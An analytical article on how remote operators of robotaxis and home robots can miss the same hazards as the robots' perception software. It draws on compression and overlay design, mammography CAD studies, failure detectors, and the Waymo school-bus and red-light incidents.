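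When the software misses an object, it has no detection to refer to a remote operator. California's definition of a disengagement also includes takeovers by a test driver for safety. If the software misses a cyclist and the test driver brakes, an analyst may record an object-detection failure and mark it as solvable by teleoperation. But the test driver saw the cyclist through the windscreen, and nobody knows whether a remote operator would have seen the cyclist on video.

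It would be more useful to divide the 708 object-detection failures into false alarms, visible objects that the software misclassified, and objects it missed altogether, then show operators the video from each. This may be impossible with the public reports, since Brecht and colleagues say that only a limited number of specific scenarios can be extracted from them. Until someone does this with better records, the 79 per cent is at most an estimate of how often an operator might get a vehicle moving again, and safety calculations should not use it as the share of perception failures that an operator would notice.

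### What people lose on video

Even a faultless camera shows an operator less detail than a bystander can see. Suppose a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view, or about 21 pixels per degree. Someone with normal eyesight can distinguish details about a sixtieth of a degree across, roughly three times as fine. A crouching child 60 centimetres tall and 40 metres away takes up a little under one degree, so the child is about 18 pixels high on the operator's screen. Zooming in enlarges those pixels but adds no detail.

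Distance is also harder to judge. A bystander has two eyes and can lean sideways to see how near objects shift against the background. An ordinary screen showing one camera gives neither cue when the robot is still. The operator then relies on shadows and the familiar sizes of things, which may be enough to recognise a bollard but not to tell whether the robot will clear it by 10 centimetres.

Dark scenes can be harder to make out on video than in person. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. Federal investigators found that the car's radar and lidar had detected her about six seconds before the impact, but the software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. A person who could see her clearly would have known at once what she was. But on the dashboard video police released,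 she becomes visible only moments before the car hits her. A remote operator watching that video would have interpreted the scene better than the software, but would have had much less time to do it.

### From still images to streets and kitchens

None of the kappa experiments tested remote operators, whose task is easier in some ways and harder in others. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and had to name an object they knew was there. An operator usually has several seconds and a moving picture, but has to find the hazard first, perhaps while answering a question about something else.

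Wolff and colleagues point out that people make fewer mistakes when they can look for longer, and that the remaining mistakes are more erratic because more of them come from lapses of attention and slips in responding. These have little to do with what is difficult for the software, so for clearly visible hazards the operator's errors may be close to independent of the robot's. A longer look may not help much with clear glass or a dark coat on an unlit road, which the software is also more likely to miss.

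The software's task differs from the laboratory test as well. A robotaxi combines many frames, often with lidar and radar, and can avoid an object without naming it correctly. If it labels a pram as a shopping trolley but tracks the pram's position correctly, the mistake may have no consequences. Counting naming errors could therefore exaggerate the number of dangerous failures, and it gives little information about objects that the software never detects.

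When a humanoid robot handles objects, judging their position may matter more than recognising them. Suppose a humanoid is taking a wine glass from a draining rack, and its software mistakes the glass for a reflection. The operator recognises the glass immediately and tells the robot to pick it up. But the operator and the software both have to judge the distance to the rim from the same faint edges in the image, and an error of two centimetres could knock the glass over. The operator may well misjudge that distance in the same way as the software, even after correcting its mistake about what the object is.

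## What happens to the picture before the operator sees it

An operator can correct the software's mistake only if the hazard is still visible on the screen. Suppose the delivery robot from the first section now has a clean lens. Its camera records the crouching child in front of a dark hedge, but the perception software labels the child's pixels as hedge. Other software then selects, compresses, marks up and sometimes redraws the video before the operator sees it. If that software uses the perception output to prioritize parts of the video, the operator may see the child less clearly than the camera recorded, or not at all.

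### Choosing which cameras to send

A vehicle with eight cameras records more video than a mobile connection can reliably carry. *Optimizing traffic signs and lights visibility for the teleoperation of autonomous vehicles* (Dror and Hadar, 2024) describes an earlier scheme that ranks the camera views by importance in the current driving situation. A car about to turn left would presumably send a sharper picture of its left side than of its right.

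If the software ranks camera views only by the planned turn, a missed object doesn't change the ranking. On a left turn, the operator gets the left view whether or not the software has detected a cyclist there. Ranking views by detected objects is riskier, because a robot that has missed a child won't rank the camera that shows the child higher for that reason. The operator may be able to open the other views, but is unlikely to when the robot's question is about a scooter straight ahead.

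### Compression that follows the detections

All video compression discards detail, but some methods discard more in parts of the image that seem unimportant. Dror and Hadar's method divides each frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels into blocks of 64 by 64. Software labels every pixel with a class, and the classes are sorted into three quality groups. Traffic signs and traffic lights get the best quality. Roads, pavements, vehicles and pedestrians keep roughly the quality they would have under standard compression. Sky, trees, low vegetation, buildings and anything unlabelled get the worst. A block goes into the top group if more than 512 of its 4,096 pixels show signs or lights, into the middle group if more than 512 show classes from that group, and otherwise into the bottom group.

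On a simulated drive down Lombard Street in San Francisco, with one megabit per second available, the method made a warning sign easy to read when standard compression had left it barely legible. The blocks with signs gained more than 5 decibels in peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of how closely a compressed image matches the original. The bottom group lost about 3 decibels, which roughly doubles the squared error in its pixels.

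When the software fails to recognise a child, the picture quality around the child depends on how it labels the child's pixels. If it labels them as pavement, which is in the middle group, the block keeps its ordinary quality and the operator loses nothing. If it labels them as hedge or wall, or gives them no label, they count towards the bottom group. A block containing a small object can end up in the bottom group even when the software labels the object correctly. A crouching child 40 metres away is about 18 pixels high on the screen and covers perhaps 200 pixels, too few to lift a block that otherwise contains only hedge out of the bottom group.

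Dror and Hadar chose the threshold partly to avoid wasting bandwidth on the few stray pixels that real software mislabels. But a small patch of "pedestrian" pixels in a hedge might be the only part of a child that the software labelled correctly.

They used the simulator's own labels, which are always correct, so they measured how the method performs when perception makes no mistakes. They also list other ways to choose the important blocks. One favours only blocks that contain detected objects, so every missed object gets the worst quality. Another uses lidar to separate blocks by distance. If it kept nearby blocks sharp, a child close to the robot would appear sharp to the operator even if no software had recognised the child, provided the lidar registered something there.

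A loss of 3 decibels matters more for a small, dark figure at a distance, which takes up only a few faint pixels in the original image, than for a child two metres from the bumper, who would still be visible.

### Predicted and reconstructed frames

Ordinary video compression fills in parts of the picture. To save data, the encoder describes most frames as changes from an earlier frame. If a block changes only slightly and bandwidth is short, the encoder may send no update, and the operator's computer repeats the old block. A child in a dark coat moving in front of a dark hedge may change the pixels too little to trigger an update. When data packets are lost, software can also fill the gaps by copying from earlier frames, which leaves a small area of old picture inside the live one.

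A predictive display redraws the latest frame as the scene should look now, to hide network delay. The simplest kind shifts the whole image to account for the robot's movement. A more elaborate kind also moves each tracked object along its expected path. If the robot's perception system has missed a cyclist, the display has no path for him, so it moves him with the background. The operator then sees him where he was half a second ago, while the cars around him appear in their predicted places.

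Learned reconstruction could mislead operators more than conventional compression. The robot sends a small amount of data, and a neural network on the operator's side produces a detailed image from it, using patterns from its training. If the data hardly distinguish the child from the hedge, the network may draw convincing leaves where the child is. The reconstructed hedge can look perfectly sharp, without the blockiness that lets an operator see that heavy conventional compression has removed detail.

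Office scanners had a similar fault without any neural network. In 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox machines changed digits in scanned documents because their compression reused one stored image for characters that looked alike. The wrong digits were crisp, so they did not look like errors.

### Overlays

Overlays leave most of the video intact but direct the operator's attention. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) presents an interface for remotely commanding an automated vehicle, with three main kinds of overlay. A marker highlights the obstacle that triggered the vehicle's request for help. A virtual red wall appears in front of the vehicle when it brakes. A projected path, which lengthens with speed, shows where the vehicle is heading and how far away it will stop. The overlays are in the centre of the screen, so the operator doesn't need to look towards the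 edges.

If perception has missed the child, the software marks the scooter but not the child. The red wall doesn't appear either, because the software hasn't calculated a need to brake, and an operator may take its absence as a sign that the way is clear. After hundreds of requests in which the marked object was the only problem, an operator has learned to look there first, and perhaps only there.

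The projected path is more useful in this situation because it shows where the robot is about to go. An operator who follows the line along the pavement will look straight at a child in the robot's way. However, a badly calibrated camera can put the line in the wrong place.

### Displays drawn from the robot's model

Some screens replace video with a graphic drawn from the environment model, or show the two side by side, as Waymo does. The graphic needs little bandwidth and can show the scene from above, which helps in judging gaps. But if the software misses a child, the graphic shows empty pavement there, which looks the same as pavement the robot has measured well. If the software labels a child as a bin, the operator sees a drawing of a bin, without the posture or movement that might have allowed a person to correct the label.

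The graphic can also hide the software's uncertainty. Suppose the software calculates a 40 per cent probability that something is crouching by the hedge, but the display draws only objects above 50 per cent. The operator sees empty pavement, although the robot has some evidence of a hazard.

A display may also include an assessment of the sensor data. In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) built a remote control centre for parcel delivery and tried it with a model car and a full-size vehicle. Its screen shows camera and lidar data beside a summary that includes whether the camera images are valid and whether any object is inside a safe zone around the vehicle. The software calculates that zone from the vehicle's speed and steering angle.

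The validity check measures only image sharpness. A frozen frame of clear pavement is sharp and would pass, so the operator would see a stale picture marked as valid. The safe-zone check uses lidar and could reveal a child whom the camera software had missed. If the lidar also missed something, such as a glass door, the summary would show an empty zone. These results matter most after an emergency stop, because only the safety driver can release the brake.

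### Blurring people in home robots

Privacy software removes part of the picture on purpose. Owners of NEO, 1X's humanoid home robot, can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it doesn't know, according to the company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025). The expert sees the home through the cameras in the robot's head, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. 1X's product page, also titled *NEO Home Robot*, lists a pair of fisheye cameras.

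The launch statement doesn't mention blurring, and press accounts of the feature differ. The Robot Report writes that 1X promised the ability to blur people's faces, while SMARTmania describes a promise to blur the people themselves. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports only that NEO can "potentially" blur people. How much of a person is blurred matters for safety, because a blur over the whole body may hide a toddler's hand on the edge of the dishwasher door, which the expert could still see if only the face were blurred.

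The software can blur only the people it detects, so a person it misses stays sharp, which is the opposite of what happens with compression that follows the detections. That person loses privacy, but the expert can see them clearly. The safety risk comes from the people the software does detect, because the blur hides what they are doing or holding. False detections can also hide objects. If the software mistakes a coat on a chair for a person, the blur may also cover a glass in front of it.

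The expert can still see that a blurred person is there and keep the robot's arms away. Replacing people with an invented background would be much more dangerous. Road to VR also reports that, according to 1X's founder, NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things, which limits the harm an expert could do by accident. On the street, an operator can't tell whether a pedestrian with a blurred face is looking at the robot.

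### Mammograms with wrong prompts

Breast screening experiments provide some of the most detailed evidence on how much wrong machine output affects someone who can still see the original picture. In breast screening, specialists called readers examine X-ray images and decide whether to recall a patient for more tests. A computer-aided detection program marks areas that might be cancer. These marks, called prompts, are a kind of overlay, although the readers in these experiments saw them on a paper copy and had the unmarked films in front of them.

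In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) wanted to know how often people miss the cancers that the program has missed. They needed this rate for their group's 2003 probability model. An earlier trial with 50 readers had included only about 16 such cancers, so they put together a harder set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The program had marked 10 of the cancers correctly and missed the other 20, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on nine.

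Twenty readers judged the 60 cases with the prompts. All had taken part in the earlier trial, and nobody told them that the program would miss far more cancers this time. They were asked to study the films as usual and pay particular attention to any prompted areas. On average they recalled 52 per cent of the cancers, and individual readers ranged from 27 to 70 per cent.

The result surprised the researchers, who couldn't tell whether the prompts had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they gave the same 60 cases to 19 other readers without prompts. This group recalled 68 per cent of the cancers, with a range of 50 to 87 per cent.

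| Cases | Correct decisions with prompts | Correct decisions without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers, marked only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy cases, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy cases, no marks | 94% | 88% |

From these figures, the conditional miss rate for the 20 cancers that the program missed was about 61 per cent with prompts and 43 per cent without. Readers without prompts missed only 10 per cent of the cancers the program had found, because many of the same cancers were difficult for both people and software. Wrong or missing prompts may have caused the 18-percentage-point increase among readers who saw prompts.

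The prompts may not have caused all of the difference between the two groups. The researchers couldn't randomise readers between the two conditions because they planned the second study after seeing the results of the first. They considered the groups similar in experience and qualifications, but the group with prompts had 12 radiologists and one breast clinician, while the other had six of each. Readers with prompts also did worse on the cancers that the program had marked correctly, where its output should have helped. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that the groups may have differed in some other way.

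The readers with prompts may also have been more reluctant to recall patients in general. They recalled 10 per cent of healthy patients, compared with 14 per cent without prompts. But this doesn't fully explain the result, because the rate of correct recalls minus the rate of false recalls was 42 points with prompts and 54 without.

Alberdi and colleagues then asked six senior readers to look at the 30 cancers again, knowing where each one was. Six of the cancers were probably undetectable on the films. Without those six, average sensitivity, the share of cancers recalled, was 61 per cent with prompts and 73 per cent without. The gap shrank from 16 points to 12 but was still statistically significant.

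The set was artificial, with cancer in half the cases and a program that missed two-thirds of the cancers. Readers who trusted the program because of its better record in the earlier trial had no warning that it would do worse here. Of the ten readers who completed a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than in the trial. Robot operators could realistically face a similar change, because a software update or the first snow of winter could make a robot's perception less reliable without anyone telling them.

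### The same readers with and without prompts

The earlier trial avoids the problem of different groups, because all 50 readers judged all 180 cases both with and without prompts, in an order randomised for each reader. It found no significant average effect. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) later reanalysed its data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* and found that this average hid two opposite effects. Prompts raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers for the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy cases, but lowered it by 14.5 points on the 15 difficult cancers for the six best readers.

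Multiplying these effects by the numbers of readers and cancers gives about 32 more correct recalls in the first group and 13 fewer in the second, so the prompts produced a net gain of about 19. But the losses were among the best readers on the hardest cancers, where a second opinion is most valuable.

This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. They picked out the best readers by their scores without prompts, so some of them may have scored well by luck. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this had much influence. Still, the size of the loss is uncertain: the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.4 to 25.7 points.

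### Why a missing mark can cause a miss

In *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) consider it too simple to explain these errors, as is common, by saying that people become complacent and stop checking the evidence. A reader may run out of time to finish searching after dealing with false prompts. Another may notice a faint abnormality but dismiss it because the program hasn't marked it. A third may require stronger signs of cancer before recalling a patient when the program hasn't marked anything. The last two have seen the abnormality, so telling them to look harder would make little difference.

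In robot supervision, the equivalent of the second reader is an operator who sees a dark shape by the hedge, notices it has no box, and decides it must be a shadow. This can happen even if the operator knows the boxes are unreliable. The same paper reviews laboratory experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a simulated flight with an automated aid. The researchers told them that the aid sometimes failed and that the other instruments were completely reliable. Many participants still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

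Showing operators the raw video beside the overlays may therefore not be enough. They have the evidence, but they still have to decide how much weight to give the video when the robot's output conflicts with it.

### Experiments with cued targets

Target-cueing experiments are closer to an operator's work at a screen because people search a scene for objects while a display points some of them out. Yeh (2000), in the dissertation *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that cues helped people detect the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. When the cues were only partly reliable, people found more of the unexpected targets that appeared with a cued object.

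Later research found similar effects. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024) reports that task-relevant cues narrowed people's attention and made them worse at finding targets that were not cued, and that the result also held in virtual reality. In *Fast, accurate, but sometimes too compelling support*, participants used a head-mounted display to search for objects, and for one group the cue was wrong on 17 per cent of trials. Arrows and small maps showing a target's location worked better than an icon showing what it looked like. But the most effective cue was also the one people most often followed when it was wrong, without properly checking the images.

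Both kinds of error can happen in remote assistance. A box around an empty carrier bag may lead the operator to treat the bag as an obstacle, which usually causes a short delay. A box around the scooter may keep the operator from noticing the child, who has no box. A missed hazard more closely resembles Yeh's unexpected targets, because the operator has been asked about something else.

None of these experiments tested robot operators, who look at monitors and may handle dozens of requests in a shift. The effect probably goes in the same direction for them, but the percentages from these experiments are not a reliable estimate of its size.

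### When correct overlays are worth the cost

Designers have good reasons to use overlays. NUI Lab's *visual search notifications* reports that one map display cut people's response time by eight seconds, and that a line from the person's gaze to the target saved 7.47 seconds in a 360-degree search. Kelley, McMahan and colleagues (2025) also found that having some type of cue was important in a complex visual search, and that the gaze line was particularly useful. *Guiding, not Driving* cites earlier research in which marking the reason for a request improved operators' situational awareness and shortened their reaction times. An operator looking at a single screen would probably save less than seven seconds, but even two or three would matter in an exchange that lasts only seconds.

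Whether that gain outweighs the loss depends on the operator's job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator notices 90 per cent of hazards when the display shows no boxes. When it does show boxes, the operator notices 97 per cent of the hazards that are correctly boxed and 70 per cent of those that perception missed. Boxes then increase the total number of hazards noticed as long as perception misses fewer than about 26 per cent of them.

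If perception software misses one hazard in 1,000, boxes help a remote driver a lot when the vehicle carries out every command without checking it. Among 100,000 hazards, the driver would miss 10,000 without boxes and about 3,000 with them. The driver needs to notice every hazard, including those the software has already found, because the vehicle won't brake by itself.

Now suppose that the operator only approves a path, and that the robot always stops for whatever it detects. The robot stops for the 99,900 hazards it has detected without the operator's help. Of the 100 it missed, the operator would overlook 10 without boxes and 30 with them. The boxes prevent most of the remote driver's misses, but they make this operator three times as likely to overlook a hazard that the robot missed. Hiding the boxes until the operator has looked at the plain video might prevent some of these extra misses.

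Overlays can also help with approvals when the robot has detected something but can't tell what it is. If the robot has stopped for a cloud of steam, a marker shows the operator at once what needs a decision. But the operator may judge the steam correctly and still overlook an unmarked child beside it.

Better perception leaves fewer hazards without a box, but Yeh's result suggests that people search less widely when cues are reliable. An operator who hasn't seen a wrong overlay for months may be more likely to overlook the next missed hazard than one who sees a mistake every day. Total accidents could still fall, because the system would miss fewer hazards.

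## How the robot asks for help and how the answer is checked

Even the best display helps only when the operator is looking at it, and in remote assistance the operator usually looks only after the robot's software has detected something ambiguous and requested help.

Asking for help works when the software is unsure. If the software is confident that a crouching child is a bin, it plans a path past the bin without calling anyone, so the operator has no chance to correct the mistake.

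Waymo's trouble with school buses in autumn 2025 seems to have begun with a confident mistake by its cars' software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus, then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A new software release had changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software then sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus and moved the car out of the way. It had detected the bus but misjudged the situation, and Waymo's account doesn't mention any requests for help.

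### The share of failures left uncorrected

Let r be the share of perception failures that the robot reports to an operator, and let c be the operator's conditional miss rate for those failures. Then:

share left uncorrected = (1 − r) + r × c

Suppose 80% of perception failures reach the operator (r = 0.8) and the operator misses 10% of those (c = 0.1). Of every 100 failures, 20 never reach the operator and the operator misses another 8, so the share that goes uncaught is 0.2 + 0.08, or 0.28.

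An operator who never made a mistake would still leave 20 failures uncorrected. If the robot reported 90 per cent of its failures instead, the original operator would leave only 19. Training operators is therefore of limited use when the robot doesn't call them often enough.

| Share reported (r) | Uncorrected if c = 0 | Uncorrected if c = 0.1 | Uncorrected if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 75% |
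| 0.8 | 20% | 28% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 14.5% | 52.5% |

A report counts towards r only if it arrives in time and the robot waits for the answer. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes how a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco in 2023 sent its operations centre a crash alert but dragged a trapped pedestrian without waiting for a reply.

The two quantities can also change together. Suppose better software reports 90 failures instead of 80, but the extra ten are hard to see and the operator misses six of them. The operator now misses 14 of 90, so c rises from 10 to about 16 per cent, even though the total left uncorrected falls from 28 to 24. A manager who looked only at c would conclude that the operator had got worse.

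Companies can estimate c by reviewing past requests, but r is much harder to measure. According to Interiano, Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool. May Mobility searches a database of its agents' interactions for sessions they could have handled better. An unreported failure creates no session, so neither kind of review is likely to find it.

A change in the mix of requests doesn't reveal r either. In its letter to Markey, Motional said that unusual static obstacles had fallen from about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent now. Motional plausibly credits better lane changing and obstacle avoidance, but the share would also fall if the cars had become wrongly confident about some obstacles and stopped requesting help with them.

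To measure r, a company needs a record of failures that doesn't depend on the robot asking for help. School buses in Austin carry cameras that film vehicles passing illegally. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, says these cameras are the main reason so many of the reports about Waymo came from Austin, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to see the car. NHTSA's first investigation began with a single media report from Atlanta, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency considered it highly likely that there had been similar incidents before.

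### Software that detects the robot's failures

One way to raise r is to add software that looks for signs of failure and calls the operator. Researchers have built such failure detectors for learned robot policies, neural networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) uses the policy's internal features, the numbers its network computes between image and movement, to score how likely the task is to fail. FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) calculates its score from the policy's observations and proposed movements, and it can learn from successful runs alone.

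Both detectors therefore share information with the policy they monitor. Suppose a humanoid's camera barely shows a wine glass in a draining rack, and the policy's features for that rack are almost the same as for an empty one. A detector that uses those features will probably give both scenes a similar score. It is more likely to catch a failure when the features contain signs of trouble that the policy didn't act on, for example when an object is unlike anything in the training data.

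Developers can set the alarm threshold for either detector with conformal prediction, a statistical method that here uses scores from earlier successful runs to limit false alarms in new ones. Limiting false alarms to 5 per cent doesn't limit missed failures, and the same threshold might miss a tenth of failures on one task and half on another. Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds, but a company calculating r needs the miss rate at the threshold it uses.

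Even that miss rate may not give the right r for a remote operator. SAFE and FAIL-Detect flag task failures from any cause, so they may miss a large share of perception failures even if their overall miss rate is low. The alarm must also come early enough for the operator to act on it. A detector that raises an alarm as the glass hits the floor has correctly detected a failure, but too late for the operator to prevent it.

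Lowering the threshold catches more failures but produces more unnecessary calls. In an invented example, 10 of a fleet's 100,000 decisions involve a perception failure, and a detector catches 80 per cent of the failures and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other decisions. Operators then receive eight useful calls and about 1,000 false alarms. After a hundred false alarms, an operator may approve the next call too quickly, which raises c.

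A detector with different inputs can find failures that the policy's own features don't reveal. Avride's cloud model uses different software from the robot but depends on the same cameras. A robot that compares lidar detections with camera detections can call for help when an object appears in only one list. If neither sensor detects the object, as may happen with clear glass, the lists match and the robot doesn't call.

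### What the question leaves out

When a robot asks for help, its software chooses the question. Motional's cars stop, describe the situation and propose a plan. The remote agent can approve the plan or replace it, for example with two lane changes to get around a blocked pickup area. Nuro told Markey that its remote assistants give "limited, structured input". Structured answers are quick to give, and the vehicle can process them reliably. But an operator who only has to approve or reject a plan may not look for problems the plan doesn't address.

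Agents are also under pressure to answer quickly. Motional judges its agents partly by how long they take to connect and resolve a request. That is reasonable for a service with passengers waiting, but an agent who takes the time to search the rest of the picture on every call will look slow.

A yes-or-no question focuses the operator especially narrowly on what the robot has already picked out. If a robot asks, "Is this scooter stationary?", the operator can correctly answer yes without noticing the child beside it, and the robot may treat the answer as permission to pass. Asking open questions is one remedy. A narrow question is also safer if the operator can answer "I can't tell" and the robot then stays where it is.

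### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car travelling in the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

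Three other vehicles passed the school bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before the agent answered "No". The Waymo and the car behind it then drove past while the stop arms were still extended. There was no crash.

The preliminary report does not explain why the agent gave the wrong answer, so the case does not prove a shared perception failure. The video may not have shown the lights clearly, or the agent may have looked at the wrong vehicle, misread the question or pressed the wrong button. The other drivers may also have made the bus look inactive by passing it.

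NTSB describes the weather as clear and the scene as daylit, but the picture could still have been poor because of glare, which NTSB doesn't mention. The eastbound Waymo was facing roughly towards the sun, which rises in Austin at about half past seven in mid-January. Investigators could check for glare by looking at the video the agent received.

The wording of the question may have contributed too. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a "No" could be an answer to either. The agent also can't tell from it what the car will do next. An agent who had to answer "Is it safe and legal to pass this bus?" might have looked for children and stop arms as well as lights. This is speculation about one agent, but a company could easily test both wordings on recorded scenes.

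Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether network delay had made the picture out of date. Waymo requires only a local licence from its overseas agents, but this agent was in Michigan. Waymo says the average one-way delay for its domestic agents is 150 milliseconds. A delay that short could hardly have hidden lights and stop arms that stayed active while several cars passed. A frozen or badly delayed feed could have, but the preliminary report doesn't mention one.

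A headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), presents the cause as settled, but NTSB says it is still determining the probable cause. The remote agent's answer was wrong, but an attentive agent could have given the same answer after seeing a misleading picture.

The NTSB has since added another Austin incident, from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing the root cause before then.

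On 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the January incident, Waymo finished installing new software meant to stop its cars from prioritizing getting out of a bus's way. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a separate investigation into whether this repair worked, because most of the incidents reported in its first investigation had happened after the repair. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

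The January case suggests that the repair may have been insufficient partly because a car that no longer moves out of a bus's way can still pass it if an agent tells the car that the bus's signals are inactive. NHTSA hasn't published how many of the later incidents involved an agent, and its query is meant to identify their causes.

Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging for Austin, where cameras on buses record violations, but it is weaker evidence where a citation depends on a police officer or another witness being there.

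### The red light in San Francisco

In January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light in San Francisco. Koopman, citing Forbes, attributes this to an incorrect command from a remote operator.

Platform Aeronaut reproduces a Waymo report to NHTSA whose date and details match the incident. The car had stopped at the light, then started forward while the light was still red. As it entered the junction, it detected a moped coming from the side and braked to a stop. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a halt in front of the car without touching it. Waymo reported no injuries, and filed the report because a passenger had said the moped might be damaged.

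The report does not mention a remote operator, so anyone using it to count operators' mistakes would have concluded that the car ran the red light on its own. The case shows that a car can accept a wrong answer about a traffic light and still brake for a moped that its own sensors have detected. It doesn't prove a shared perception failure, because neither Koopman's account nor the report explains why the operator was wrong.

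### When the vehicle can reject a wrong answer

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that even if an agent had stale information, its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Motional said that its car evaluates its surroundings when it executes the guidance and won't proceed if, for example, it detects an object in the planned path.

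A vehicle can check an operator's advice only against its own perception, its map and any other data it receives. That is enough when the operator's information is merely out of date. May Mobility gives a worst-case one-way delay of 500 milliseconds, and Zoox gives 333 milliseconds. If a pedestrian steps in front of the vehicle during that delay, the vehicle may detect them before they appear on the operator's screen, and it can reject the operator's approval. Zoox's claim about stale information is therefore reasonable as long as the vehicle's perception is working.

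The check is weakest when the vehicle asks for help because its own perception is unsure, since it then checks the answer against that same perception. In Austin, the car asked an agent whether the bus's signals were active. A car with a reliable answer of its own wouldn't have needed to ask, so the Austin car had little to compare the agent's "No" with.

Uncertainty is still information, though, and the vehicle doesn't have to discard it when the answer arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software gives a 70 per cent probability that the signals are active. An agent wrongly answers "No" in 5 per cent of cases with active signals, and correctly answers "No" in 95 per cent of cases with inactive ones. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

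(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.035 / 0.32, or about 11 per cent

That is a high risk to accept beside a bus full of children, even with a good agent. Suppose glare affects both the car's camera and the agent's video, so that the agent misses active signals half the time. The same calculation then gives a probability of 0.35 / 0.635, or about 55 per cent, that the signals are active. The agent's "No" is now weak evidence, and the car should stay where it is or ask again. Software that replaces its own estimate with the agent's answer would miss this risk.

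It also matters whether the vehicle checks for a possible collision or for a breach of traffic law. If the lane beside the Austin bus was empty, a check for objects in the path would have found nothing wrong, even though a child could still have stepped out from in front of the bus. According to Waymo's recall report, the cars' sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions remained fully functional as they drove past. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because those sensors can't detect a child hidden by the bus. At 20 miles per hour, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes hard needs about 10 metres to stop, and a child may appear closer than that.

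Another sensor can make the check useful, as when a clean lidar detects the child hidden by mud on the camera lens. Lidar would have been little help with the San Francisco light because it doesn't measure a lamp's colour. In Austin, it might have detected the extended stop arms but not the flashing lights. Koopman also mentions the online apps that track school buses, which Waymo could have used to avoid the buses altogether.

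A second sensor protects people only if the software acts on what it detects. Koopman notes that a Cruise car hit a city bus although its lidar had detected the bus, apparently because the camera-based part of the software overrode the lidar detection. A company that relies on lidar to catch operators' mistakes therefore has to show that a lidar detection can stop the vehicle even after an operator has approved the path.

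Letting any sensor block the car regardless of the operator's answer would solve that problem but defeat much of the purpose of remote assistance. Suppose a cloud of steam shows up in the lidar data as a solid object. The car calls an operator so that a person can overrule the lidar, but under this rule it would stay there until the steam cleared. The software has to let the operator overrule some detections, even though it can't always tell which are real. It could still limit the approval to the object in question, so that permission to drive through the steam doesn't apply to anything else the lidar detects.

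Suppose the vehicle rejects a share v of the operator's wrong answers. The share of perception failures left uncorrected is then:

(1 − r) + r × c × (1 − v)

With r at 0.8, c at 0.1 and v at 0.5, the share falls from 28 to 24 per cent. Even if the vehicle rejected every wrong answer, the 20 per cent that it never reported would remain. If the vehicle asks for help mainly when it has no other evidence, v will be well below the rate at which it rejects bad advice in tests where its sensors work perfectly.

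Koopman argues that the manufacturer should be responsible when a vehicle accepts bad advice, because the manufacturer's software determines whether advice is accepted. That would give companies a strong reason to measure v. Few companies now publish anything about it beyond an assurance that the vehicle will reject unsafe advice.

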